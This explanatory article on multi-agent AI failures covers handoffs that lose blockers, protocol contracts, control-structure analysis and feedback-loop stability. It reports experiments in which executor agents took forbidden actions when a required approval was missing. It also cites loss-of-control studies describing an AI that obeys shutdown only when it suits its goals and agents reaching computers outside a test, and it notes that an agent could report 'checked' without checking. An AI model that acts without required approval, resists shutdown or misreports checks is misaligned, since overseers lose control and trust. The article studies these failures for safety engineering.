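The team then tested repairs to damaged handoffs by replaying 64 of them through two executor routes, giving 128 runs for each version. Without repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. With four facts restored (that work must stop, what is missing, who can approve it and what to do instead), it never did. A related comparison used fresh handoffs and restored one fact at a time. The executor chose forbidden actions in 81.2% of runs without repair, 73.4% when told only what was missing, and none when told only that work must stop. The executor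 mostly needed to know that the missing approval meant it had to stop.

Under the three-part test, this is good but incomplete evidence that the handoff was at fault. The third condition is nearly met, but the repair restored information in particular messages rather than changing a general rule, and the full repair also replaced the recommended action with a safe one.

The first condition is more debatable. Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so an executor that went ahead was following its instructions. The model that wrote the handoff was also following instructions to summarize, defer or fit the blocker into a plan. Still, someone could reasonably say that this model plainly made a mistake if it called a required approval "a formality".

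The second condition holds for some models and not for others. Across all conditions, the rate of forbidden actions ranged from 0% with GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro in its thinking mode. These overall rates don't show whether a model did better because it wrote safer handoffs or because it read them more cautiously. An experiment would have to change the writing model and the reading model separately to find out.

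The rates also don't measure how often working systems lose a blocker, because the team chose kinds of handoff that might weaken one. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened 25% of blockers and caused no forbidden actions. A "normal" handoff weakened all 48 blockers and caused forbidden actions in 54.2% of runs, but it differed from the light summary in wording and format as well as length.

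### What MCP and A2A specify

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an agent to call tools, such as a database or a payment service. The Agent2Agent (A2A) specification covers communication between independent agents, which different companies may have built. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a caller sees its public description and the progress of a task, but not its tools, memory or plan. An explicit contract is therefore more important, because the caller can't inspect the other agent to find out which unit it expects.

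Both standards leave developers to settle much of what the data means. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026) lets a tool publish schemas for its inputs and results. If a tool has a result schema, the server must follow it and the client should check the results against it. The page's example of a weather tool defines temperature as a number and mentions "celsius" only in a free-text description. Another weather tool on the page returns 72°F as text. If a server put that 72 in the first tool's temperature field, the schema would accept it. A developer can require a separate unit field, but the example schema doesn't.

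A2A is even looser about structured content. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes it as "arbitrary structured data", with an optional label for the media type. That label could identify a message as JSON, a common data format, but wouldn't show whether its amounts are in cents. A2A lets agents declare extensions as required, and the project's Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, includes an error for clients that haven't declared support for a required extension. A required extension that defined payment units could therefore turn a silent mismatch into a visible error.

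Acknowledgement is clearer, but it mostly concerns whether work has finished. An MCP tool call returns a result marked "complete" or "input_required", while the receiver of an MCP notification must not reply. A2A tasks pass through states such as submitted, working and completed, and the Agentic AI Foundation lists rejected and auth-required among the additions in version 1.0. In the refund case, "completed" would be true but unhelpful. A reply of "paid 5,000 dollars" would help if the intake agent had to compare it with the customer's $50.

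A lost reply is another problem because retrying the request can produce the duplicate refund unless the request is idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* page likewise requires servers to enforce single use themselves where it matters.

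Both standards cover access in more detail than approval. MCP requires servers to implement access controls and recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call. A2A agents publish a card that can list their security requirements, although Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* marks the agent's name and description as required but not the security fields. These controls can establish who is calling and what that caller may use, but not whether the work has been reviewed. In Sun and colleagues' example, the executor might have every credential needed to send the summary even though the security review is missing. The developers therefore have to define a field for the review and a rule that blocks sending without it.

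### Checking the order of messages

Session types are a way to check the order of messages before a program runs. Kohei Honda introduced them in 1993 for two parties, and Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone extended them to larger groups in 2008. Each party gets a description of what it may send and receive, and when. For the shop, with ! for send and ? for receive:

- Intake: !Order(whole number), then either ?Paid and stop, or ?Question, !Answer and return to the choice.
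- Payments: ?Order(whole number), then either !Paid and stop, or !Question, ?Answer and return to the choice.

A checker compares the two descriptions. When one agent sends a message, the other has to be ready to receive that type of message, and when one agent chooses between options, the other has to handle each of them. If both descriptions began with "receive", each agent would wait for the other forever, and the checker would reject the pair. For three or more agents, designers write one description of the whole conversation and derive each agent's part from it. Programs that keep to their parts then can't deadlock within that conversation, as long as messages arrive and every program keeps running.

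The cents and dollars case passes the check because both teams declare the amount as a "whole number". If the intake team had written Order(Cents) and the payments team Order(Dollars), the check would fail, and the shop would find the conflict before paying anyone. So the method can catch a mismatch in meaning, but only if the teams have expressed it as a difference in type.

This guarantee is harder to get with language models, because static analysis can work out which messages a program may send but can't do the same for a model and its prompt. The usual alternative is a monitor that sits between the agents, tracks their place in the conversation and rejects messages that come at the wrong point. It isn't clear how well such monitors work for teams of language-model agents. Even a monitor that worked would enforce only the order of messages and not whether they were true, so an agent that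 skipped its check could still send "checked" at the right moment.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves rules about the order of calls to developers. Its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) dropped sessions, so the protocol treats each request separately, and a server that needs to connect several calls returns an identifier for the agent to pass back. A shop could use this to stop payments to unchecked accounts. The tool that checks an account would issue an identifier, and the payment tool would refuse any payment without an identifier it could look up. Making the identifier a required field would enforce part of this sequence, but checking against the schema alone wouldn't catch an invented identifier.

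### Shouldn't the receiver have asked?

One could argue that the payments agent is at fault, not the contract, because a careful person told to refund $5,000 for a pair of shoes would ask about it. Both protocols provide a way to ask. An MCP tool can return "input_required" when it needs a confirmation or a missing value, and VIPS's teaching page *A2A Task Handoff* describes a similar task state in which the receiving agent asks for clarification.

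Sun and colleagues' results support this objection. Damaged handoffs had led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs. When the executor received the same handoffs with an instruction to check for visible authorization, the rate fell to 1.6%. With an instruction to request human approval, it fell to zero. These executors could act safely on a poor handoff when told what to look for.

But the instruction to check came from the experimenters, and it is in effect a new rule for receiving handoffs. The equivalent for the shop would be "never pay an amount without a stated unit", which changes the contract even if only one team has to write it. The check also protects only the agent that performs it. 95.3% of the handoffs still misrepresented or omitted the blocker, so another agent that read one later would start from the same bad account.

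A more capable model might not need the instruction, but the evidence is mixed. Extra reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop and ask. GPT-5.4 made 12 forbidden choices in 68 runs with its thinking mode on and none in 68 runs with it off, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did better with thinking on.

An agent also has to notice that it needs to ask. A blank departure airport is obvious, but "5000" seems clear to an agent whose specification defines every amount as dollars, even if the sender meant cents. The size of the amount is a clue here, but it would be a weaker one in a shop that sells both $50 lamps and $5,000 sofas.

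A confirmation can expose a handoff error only if the answer contains new information. If the payments agent asks "please confirm 5000", the intake agent will confirm it, whereas "Is that 5,000 dollars?" would expose the mistake. Zhou and colleagues found the same limit with corrupted evidence. When only the first delivery was corrupt, checking it and fetching the evidence again rescued all 18 runs in a layout with one path, but the same protection rescued none when the fault also corrupted the new deliveries.

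The objection is strongest where a duty to check already exists. In the Reddit run with the missing evidence fields, the verifier accepted a message that, under the evaluation contract, it should have rejected. If the verifier had been given that rule, it broke its specification, and the first condition of the test fails. In that case the damaged message and the skipped check were a joint failure, and the verifier was at fault for the skipped check. The payments agent had no such rule. The shop can add one, and any agent that then pays an amount without a unit will be at fault too.

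## How does control-structure analysis explain a failure?

The three-part test can show that the shop's contract is faulty, but it doesn't explain why nobody gave the payments agent a rule about units, or why nobody noticed a $5,000 refund on a $50 pair of shoes. To answer either question, investigators have to look at the people involved and the information that never reached them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built an accident model around such questions, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), and described it in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP includes procedures for studying the interactions that Perrow's normal accident theory gives investigators a reason to examine.

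### Safety as a control problem

In STAMP, a system is safe while its behaviour stays within certain limits, called safety constraints. One constraint for the shop is that a refund must equal the amount the shop approved. Anyone or anything that enforces a constraint is a controller, which could be a thermostat, a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. Each controller has:

- a control algorithm, the rules or procedures it uses to choose what to do
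- a process model, its picture of the thing it controls and how that thing changes
- control actions, the commands it gives
- feedback, the information that comes back and updates the process model.

A thermostat's process model holds little more than the room's current temperature and the target. If the sensor sticks at 15 degrees, the thermostat will keep heating a room that has reached 30, and each command will be correct according to its model.

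Controllers form a hierarchy. The payments agent controls the payment service, a team controls the agent by writing its specification, and a manager controls the team. An accident means control was inadequate somewhere in this structure. Either a controller omitted a necessary command, mistimed it or gave an unsafe one, or the process it controls didn't carry out a good command.

A broken part can cause a failure, but so can a command that fits the controller's model of the situation when that model is wrong. The software on the Mars Polar Lander shut down the descent engines because its process model wrongly showed that the spacecraft had already landed. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship to leave because he wrongly believed its doors were closed.

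### Two procedures

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for such problems before an accident. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

1. List the losses that matter to the people affected, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up.
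3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why a controller might do one of these things. Each explanation is a loss scenario, and the analyst turns it into a requirement.

In Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), the analyst starts from an accident and draws the control structure that existed at the time. The analyst then asks what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right given the information it had. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a way to audit harmful outcomes in multi-agent systems, describes CAST as deliberately blame-free because the analyst asks why and how the accident happened rather than who was at fault. Blaming the operators, as at Three Mile Island, leaves in place the conditions that made their mistake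 seem sensible.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. Each plane carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend.

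BFU is Germany's air accident investigation bureau, and BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | air traffic controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb; the crew begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew follows |
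| 21:35:03 | air traffic controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:19 | | crew reports the TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | collision at 34,890 feet | collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's altitude had two controllers in Leveson's sense, the air traffic controller and TCAS, and they gave opposite commands. Neither had feedback about the other's command. The two TCAS units gave compatible advice, so the planes would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed it.

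BFU names two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS advice. A tool that had to name one step could return either, depending on its rule. An analyst using CAST would also ask why those actions made sense at the time. The recordings suggest some answers, although BFU did not present its report as a CAST analysis.

The air traffic controller saw two planes at the same height and told the Tupolev to descend, which is an ordinary way to separate them. He could not have learned from the Boeing's crew that it was also descending until 13 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew was already acting on his order when TCAS advised a climb. A copilot pointed out the contradiction, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the order and told the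 crew that the other plane was to their right, although their display showed it on the left. This mismatch may have made it harder for them to tell whether the order and the TCAS advice concerned the same plane.

The systemic causes BFU identified explain why the crew had no clear way to resolve the contradiction. The rules on TCAS from the international aviation body, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradicted one another. The Swiss air navigation company had also for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested, and disciplining the crew would not have changed that practice or the rules.

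### The refund as a control structure

We can apply STPA to the cents and dollars case in the same way, on a smaller scale, if we include the two teams and assume that one manager supervises both. The losses are financial losses to the shop or its customers. The hazard is a payment that differs from the approved refund.

| Controller | What it controls | What it believes | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
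| Manager | the two teams | the agents fit together | a comparison of the specifications |
| Intake team | the intake agent | the receiver will read cents | how the receiver uses an order |
| Payments team | the payments agent | orders arrive in dollars | what the sender means by an amount |
| Intake agent | the payments agent, through its orders | "5000" asks for $50 | the amount paid |
| Payments agent | the payment service | "5000" means $5,000 | the amount the shop approved |

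The command to pay can be unsafe in each of the four ways:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Withheld when needed | the customer never gets an approved refund |
| Given when unsafe | the agent pays $5,000 when the shop approved $50 |
| Given at the wrong time | the agent pays before the shop has approved anything |
| Continued too long | a refund in instalments carries on after the customer has the full amount |

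The second row describes what happened. The loss scenario combines the two beliefs about "5000" with a reply of "completed" that leaves out the amount. As a result, the only agent that read the customer's request for $50 never learns that $5,000 went out.

The scenario also includes the teams above the agents in the control structure, because each team could reasonably suppose that comparing the specifications was someone else's job. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a similar case, in which a typing error on the tape that supplied data to the flight software caused the loss of a Titan rocket and its satellite. No group of developers tested the software with the real tape, because each thought another group was doing so.

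Several constraints follow. The payments agent must not pay an amount without a stated unit. Before any money moves, it must send the amount and currency it is about to pay back to the intake agent, which must check them against the approved refund. Feedback that arrives after the payment can protect only later refunds. Someone must also compare the specifications whenever either team changes one.

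The missing feedback is the most useful part of the finding. A control diagram has a place for feedback on every command, so it shows when feedback is missing, whereas a graph of messages can't easily show a reply that nobody sent. Leveson's principle is that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and the shop had no channel for measuring the amount paid.

An analyst using this method can still miss a difference in units. If the analyst writes "amount of refund" in both agents' process models, the two entries will look identical. To find the difference, the analyst has to write down how each controller interprets the number, which requires reading the specifications or asking the teams.

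### Applications to AI

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA's four steps carried over, but some components changed roles. The sepsis model only advises physicians, who are meant to control it, but if a hospital requires them to use it, the model constrains their decisions and in effect becomes their controller. The team also found hazards that arise when a model's abilities change after retraining or an update but its safeguards stay the same. A lack of feedback between groups was common to the case studies, as when developers train a model on data that another group collected earlier.

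*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the steps to one agent with three tools, which list calendar events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason. Each tool worked as intended, and the harm came from passing the output of one into another.

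Their analysis starts from the user's privacy and the colleagues' need for prompt notice, and derives two rules that software can enforce. No email may contain details that should be kept from its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. In a formal model, a checker quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them, though it searched only runs of limited length. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The approach is attractive for the shop because a program outside both agents could block an order without a unit, regardless of either model's output.

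Users of STPA have given more attention to loss of control over AI than to ordinary multi-agent errors. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) drew up a table of prompts for analysts, one of which describes an AI that obeys a shutdown command only when the command suits its own goals. They are particularly concerned about commands that come too late, since an AI may act much faster than the person supervising it.

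In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting directly or indirectly on the company's code. One unsafe control action is the safety team stopping the agent only after it has done damage. This can happen without any part breaking, because the signal waits in a queue or the approval procedure takes too long. One of the monitoring loops they question has a 30-minute delay.

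They also used two related methods. The first checks published safety policies for missing parts of a control loop and produced about 50 items. For example, the policies named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. The second looks for ways that ordinary variation can gradually weaken a well-designed system. They found that an agent's code becomes the background for its next task and for the tests that judge it, so a bias in the agent could gradually become the standard used to check it.

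Published STPA studies of several language-model agents cooperating on a task are harder to find. Barrett and colleagues put such systems outside their scope. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes fairly close, since it applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool whose controllers include a language model, a layer of validators, a voting system, an export gate and an engineer on call. One hazard it identifies is emailing a report with unresolved validation errors. On a larger scale, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses STPA and public registers of algorithms to map AI governance as a control structure.

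Published CAST analyses of incidents involving AI agents are hard to find. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a different framework that traces an incident through a chain of causes, including an agent's errors in observing, understanding, deciding and acting. Leveson rejects chains of events as too simple a picture of causation. Such a chain would explain an invented discount well, but to explain the refund it would have to include an error of understanding that neither agent made.

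The Hugging Face incident would be a good subject for CAST. Feedback failed twice, since the monitors weren't running and the May warning never reached the right leaders. A CAST analyst would then ask what the people running the tests believed about the agents' isolation, and why they thought it was acceptable to run the tests without monitors.

### Does it find hazards that other methods miss?

Barrett and colleagues repeat the claim that STPA has found hazards that common, less structured methods missed. They cite Leveson for systems without AI and one earlier study for an AI system. They didn't compare methods themselves, and they don't claim that their method is the best.

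Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of a model alone would not have produced their findings. This is surely right, since testing what a model can do doesn't show who has the authority to stop it. But their argument doesn't show that STPA does better than an experienced engineer with a checklist and the same number of hours. They also haven't confirmed that the hazards occur in practice, which would require access to a company's operations. A stronger test would give two groups the same system and the same time, one with STPA and one without, and later count how many real incidents each group had anticipated. It should also count false alarms, because a group could anticipate more incidents just by listing more hazards.

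STAMP's categories of inadequate control are so broad that an analyst can describe almost any accident in them afterwards, so accident records can't show whether its account of accidents is correct. STAMP can still be useful, and researchers can test this by checking whether its questions lead people to repairs they would otherwise have missed.

Another weakness is that analysts may disagree. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents, but they argue that the method makes these judgements visible so that others can check them. In Rismani and colleagues' study, one lead analyst carried out all three analyses and the co-authors reviewed them, which is sensible but doesn't measure agreement. Researchers who label decisive errors, by contrast, have measured how often they disagree with each other.

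Control-structure analysis takes considerable work. For the insulin system, the lead analyst met two researchers every month for eight months. Analysing the image generators required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats the effort the method requires, rather than its value, as the main limit on its use, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items to record can grow exponentially.

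The number of questions to answer grows with the number of links that carry commands. The shop's structure has six, counting one from the manager to each team, so the four ways a command can be unsafe give 24 questions. Ten agents that can all instruct one another have 90 links, which give 360 questions. The answer to each question can also depend on circumstances, and ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations. Language models can help draft the lists. Carlucci and colleagues used them to propose and group loss scenarios, but caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

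The analysis also produces an unranked list. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, reports Leveson's view that the probability of an accident is unknowable. Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their hazards because they lack data on frequency and severity. An engineer investigating one failed refund is in a better position, because the shop can add a proposed constraint, rerun the refund and check whether the customer gets $50.

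CAST doesn't determine who should pay for the harm, either. *AUDITA* argues that liability, insurance and regulation also require an account of who contributed and how much, and proposes producing both that account and the control-structure analysis from the same record. The Shapley scores from earlier sections are a way to measure those contributions, and they have all the difficulties of dividing a joint effect.

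### When the structure changes during a run

Leveson expects control structures to change, but treats it as a hazard when one part changes without the others. In 1994, for example, American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had newer radios with a jam-resistant mode that the helicopters couldn't receive, and the helicopters were missing from the list of aircraft that needed the older mode. Control structures can change much faster in multi-agent AI systems, where an orchestrating agent can create a new agent in seconds, than in an air force that replaces its radios over years.

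If OpenAI had drawn a diagram before the July tests, the diagram would have shown each agent under the test software, with no links between agents. During the run, some agents became coordinators and one agent's "GO" worked as a command, so the diagram would have missed the links that mattered most.

Other parts of the analysis would have remained more useful. STPA begins with hazards to the whole system, and "an agent reaches a computer outside the test" is a hazard no matter how the agents organize themselves. A limit on network access that is enforced outside the agents doesn't require knowing which agent will lead.

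Rismani and colleagues recommend treating the control relationships in the diagram as dependent on context. One way to do this with agents is to draw roles instead of named agents, and to treat "create a sub-agent" as a command that can be unsafe like any other. Suppose the shop's payments agent creates a helper during a sale. It might pass on the orders but not the rule about units, give the helper authority over refunds that the payments agent is still paying, or shut the helper down before it confirms a payment. The corresponding constraint is that the payment service accepts requests only from agents that have the current contract, and accepts each refund only once.

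The investigator has to use the trace to rebuild the control structure that existed when the failure occurred. The trace must therefore record which agent created which, what instructions and permissions each was given, and when those changed.

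## When do agents that are stable alone become unstable together?

A control diagram shows which agents respond to one another but not how strongly. Suppose the shop adds two agents to manage its lamp stock. A sales agent forecasts how many lamps customers will want, and a stock agent decides how many to keep. Each takes the other's last figure and adds 20% for safety.

Either agent alone, given a fixed figure of 100, returns 120 and stops. Together they form a feedback loop, because each agent's output comes back as part of its input. After one trip round the loop, 100 has become 144, and after ten trips it is about 3,800. In each agent's process model, the other's figure counts as new information about demand, although demand hasn't changed.

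A component's gain is the factor by which it multiplies its input. Each agent here has a gain of 1.2, so the loop gain is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. A loop is stable if a limited disturbance can have only a limited effect. This loop is unstable because any extra lamps in a figure are multiplied by 1.44 on every trip around it.

| Change to the loop | Loop gain | Figure after ten trips, starting from 100 |
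|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 3,834 |
| One agent stops adding a margin | 1.20 | 619 |
| Both agents stop adding a margin | 1.00 | 100 |
| One agent takes off 20% instead | 0.96 | 66 |
| The sales agent starts from the sales records | 0 | 144 |

The fourth row is stable but not much use, since the figure keeps shrinking while customers still want 100 lamps. The last row cuts the link from the stock agent back to the sales agent, so the figure settles at 144, which is more than customers want.

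### The small-gain theorem

Real agents don't multiply every signal by the same number. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, developed a stability test for components whose responses are irregular or change over time. The test, now called the small-gain theorem, requires only an upper limit on how much each component can amplify a signal.

The theorem has two conditions. First, each component must be stable alone, with constants γ and b such that, for every input,

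size of output ≤ γ × (size of input) + b

Second, the product of the two gains, γ₁γ₂, must be less than 1. Every signal in the loop then stays bounded as long as the outside disturbances do. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked version of the proof.

The main step is short. Ignore b, and let a disturbance of size d enter at the first component, whose total input has size x. That input consists of d and whatever returns from the loop, which is at most γ₁γ₂x. So x ≤ d + γ₁γ₂x, and therefore

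x ≤ d / (1 − γ₁γ₂)

A stable loop can still turn a small, persistent error into a large one. With a loop gain of 0.96, the limit is 25 times d, so if a faulty record adds one lamp to the figure on every trip, the error will build up towards 25 lamps.

The theorem's condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A loop that fails the test may still be stable, because gain measures the size of a response and ignores its direction. An agent that strongly corrects errors can have the same gain as one that adds to them.

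### What delay and limits change

Delay matters most in loops that depend on correction. LibreTexts' *The Stability Problem* explains that a high-gain system tends to overcorrect when its corrections take time to show up in the error it measures.

Suppose a counting agent reports how far the stock is from its target, and an ordering agent removes the whole difference each day. With today's report, a surplus of 10 lamps disappears in one step. With yesterday's report, the ordering agent keeps correcting errors that have already changed:

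| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps above target | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The stock swings forever between 10 too many and 10 too few. If the ordering agent removed only half the reported difference, the swings would die out. The small-gain theorem can't be used to prove that even the version without the delay is stable, because a warehouse keeps whatever arrives and so has no finite gain. When a loop does satisfy the theorem, adding a delay can't make it unstable, since delaying a signal doesn't enlarge it. A delay also wouldn't stabilize the pair with the 20% margins. Their figure would still grow by the same factor on each trip around the loop, but each trip would take longer.

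Limits, which engineers call saturation, stop growth without removing its cause. If the warehouse holds 1,000 lamps, the figure reaches 1,000 on the seventh trip and stays there, at ten times what customers want. If the loop instead overcorrected by more each time, the same limits would produce a steady swing between too many lamps and too few.

### Whose gain is it?

An engineer who tests the agents one at a time would probably find no fault in either. Removing either margin leaves a loop gain of 1.2, so the figure still grows, much as stopping either sender of the confidential file left the leak in place. But lowering either agent's factor below 1/1.2 (about 0.83) or cutting either link makes the loop stable. EMFA's search for persistent loops would probably still point to whichever agent went first.

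One can object that the loop's gain can be divided between the agents, because multiplying gains is the same as adding their logarithms. If two agents have equal gains, a log gain of 0.365 for the loop splits into about 0.182 for each. The division is more informative when the agents differ. With gains of 1.5 and 0.9, the log gains are 0.405 and −0.105, which add up to 0.300, so the first agent accounts for more than all of the growth and the second reduces it.

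Sober's objection to dividing up causes that interact doesn't apply to these shares, because the contributions add on this scale. The shares also show how large a repair must be, since any change that removes more than 0.300 from the total will stabilise the loop. They don't show which agent should change. If a hospital needs a 50% margin on a medicine, for example, the better repair is to stop the second agent from feeding its figure back. The division is also less neat when an agent belongs to several loops, because the gains of parallel paths are added before they are multiplied.

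The original refund case has no loop, because the intake agent receives nothing back about the amount. But suppose the payments agent replied "paid 5000" without a unit, which the intake agent would read as $50. The order multiplies the amount by 100 and the reply divides it by 100, so the loop gain is 1. The error would not grow, but the intake agent would not see the overpayment.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

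American share prices fell sharply that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report in September. It describes a large investor who planned to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

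Fast automated traders bought many of these contracts and resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The reselling raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. Trading then paused automatically for five seconds, and the price of the futures soon began to recover.

A simplified calculation, meant as an illustration and not a measurement from the crash, shows how the two sides can be unstable together even if each is stable alone. If each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would sell another 0.09m contracts in response. The loop gain exceeds 1 when m is above about 11. A seller who ignored volume would not have created this loop, however much the resellers traded.

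People disputed the causes for years. The company that ran the futures exchange objected that more than half of the investor's contracts had traded while prices were rising. In 2015, American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel. In 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders hadn't changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. Much of this argument is about what started or fed the selling, and settling it wouldn't by itself establish how much the loop amplified the selling. To measure that, an investigator would have to rerun the market without the rule that tied sales to volume, which is impossible.

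### Can model error count as a disturbance?

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys language models in systems such as robots, vehicles and communication networks. It recommends making the model a slow supervisor that sets goals or limits for a fast, conventional controller. Each weakness of the model then corresponds to a familiar engineering problem: its response time is a delay, a failed call is a lost message, and a false statement is a disturbance of limited size.

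If the fast controller keeps the system bounded under any limited disturbance, it should also tolerate limited errors from the model. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem". It still lacks a reliable limit on the model's error, which the model's confidence can't provide because it may be just as high when the model is wrong. Du and Chan also find that published work on groups of agents almost never certifies stability.

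Treating error as an outside disturbance also misses the problem in the lamp example, because the stock agent's excess depends on the sales agent's last figure and so is part of the feedback. An investigator who recorded each excess as a separate disturbance would see the disturbances grow but couldn't explain why.

### Amplified orders

The clearest experiments use the Beer Game, a classroom exercise about supply chains. Every week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and shipments typically take two weeks. The game contains feedback, because a late delivery leaves a player short of stock and may prompt a larger order, which makes the next shortage worse.

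Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language-model agents and ran the same game 30 times. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the variation increased up the chain and from week to week within a role. This happened even when customers wanted exactly four units every week, so changes in demand can't explain it.

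To measure the effect, Long and colleagues divide the variance of one agent's orders across runs by the variance of its neighbour's. These ratios multiply along the chain, so their logarithms add, but they differ from gains in two ways. First, variance is a squared measure, so a ratio of 1.44 means that orders are spread 1.2 times as widely. Second, an agent can raise the ratio without amplifying anything. If a wholesaler passes on the retailer's orders plus random errors of its own with the same variance, the ratio is 2. Separating amplification from added errors requires changing the retailer's order and observing the wholesaler's response.

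The attempted repairs are informative too:

- Taking the most common answer from 10 or 100 samples for each decision did not reduce the variation between runs.
- A hard budget for each agent cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.
- Training one shared Qwen model on the experience of all four roles cut its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353.
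- Training a separate model for each role, on that role's costs alone, reduced the variation only mildly and left extreme orders.

The budget acts as a limit of the kind described above. The training results suggest that an agent can learn to behave steadily in a loop, but may not learn enough from experience in its own role alone. This is some evidence for repairing agents rather than the links between them, provided the training covers the whole chain.

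Changing the information that agents share can also help. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical models amplified orders up the chain, and sharing information reduced the variance in all four configurations tested. Long and colleagues found that showing every agent the current customer demand lowered costs for all the models, but adding five weeks of history and analysis made the more advanced ones do worse than with current demand alone.

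### Repetition and drift

Conversations between agents can also fail by making no progress. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many exchanges between two models became repetitive after some steps, though each reply was at most 50 tokens, or a few dozen words. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, chat and files fell into conversational loops that used up resources. The messages in such a loop may be stable in the engineering sense, even though each turn adds to the cost of running the models.

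*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a scanner for loops that lack an adequate stopping rule. The scanner found 74 possible cases in 6,549 agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Some of these loops involve only a single model that retries until it succeeds. Nineteen could fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in, as messages or stored state accumulate. The count shows what the scanner can find, but it doesn't measure how often deployed agents fail to stop. When the loop is an exchange between agents, the natural fix is to set a turn limit in the workflow rather than in either agent.

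Text can also drift as models rework it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models and found that properties such as toxicity and length moved towards particular values, with a stronger pull for toxicity. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed one model's output back to it. The meaning settled when the model paraphrased the text, but kept shifting when it negated the text. Neither experiment produced a sustained oscillation, and it isn't clear how often groups of language-model agents oscillate.

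### Estimating gain from traces

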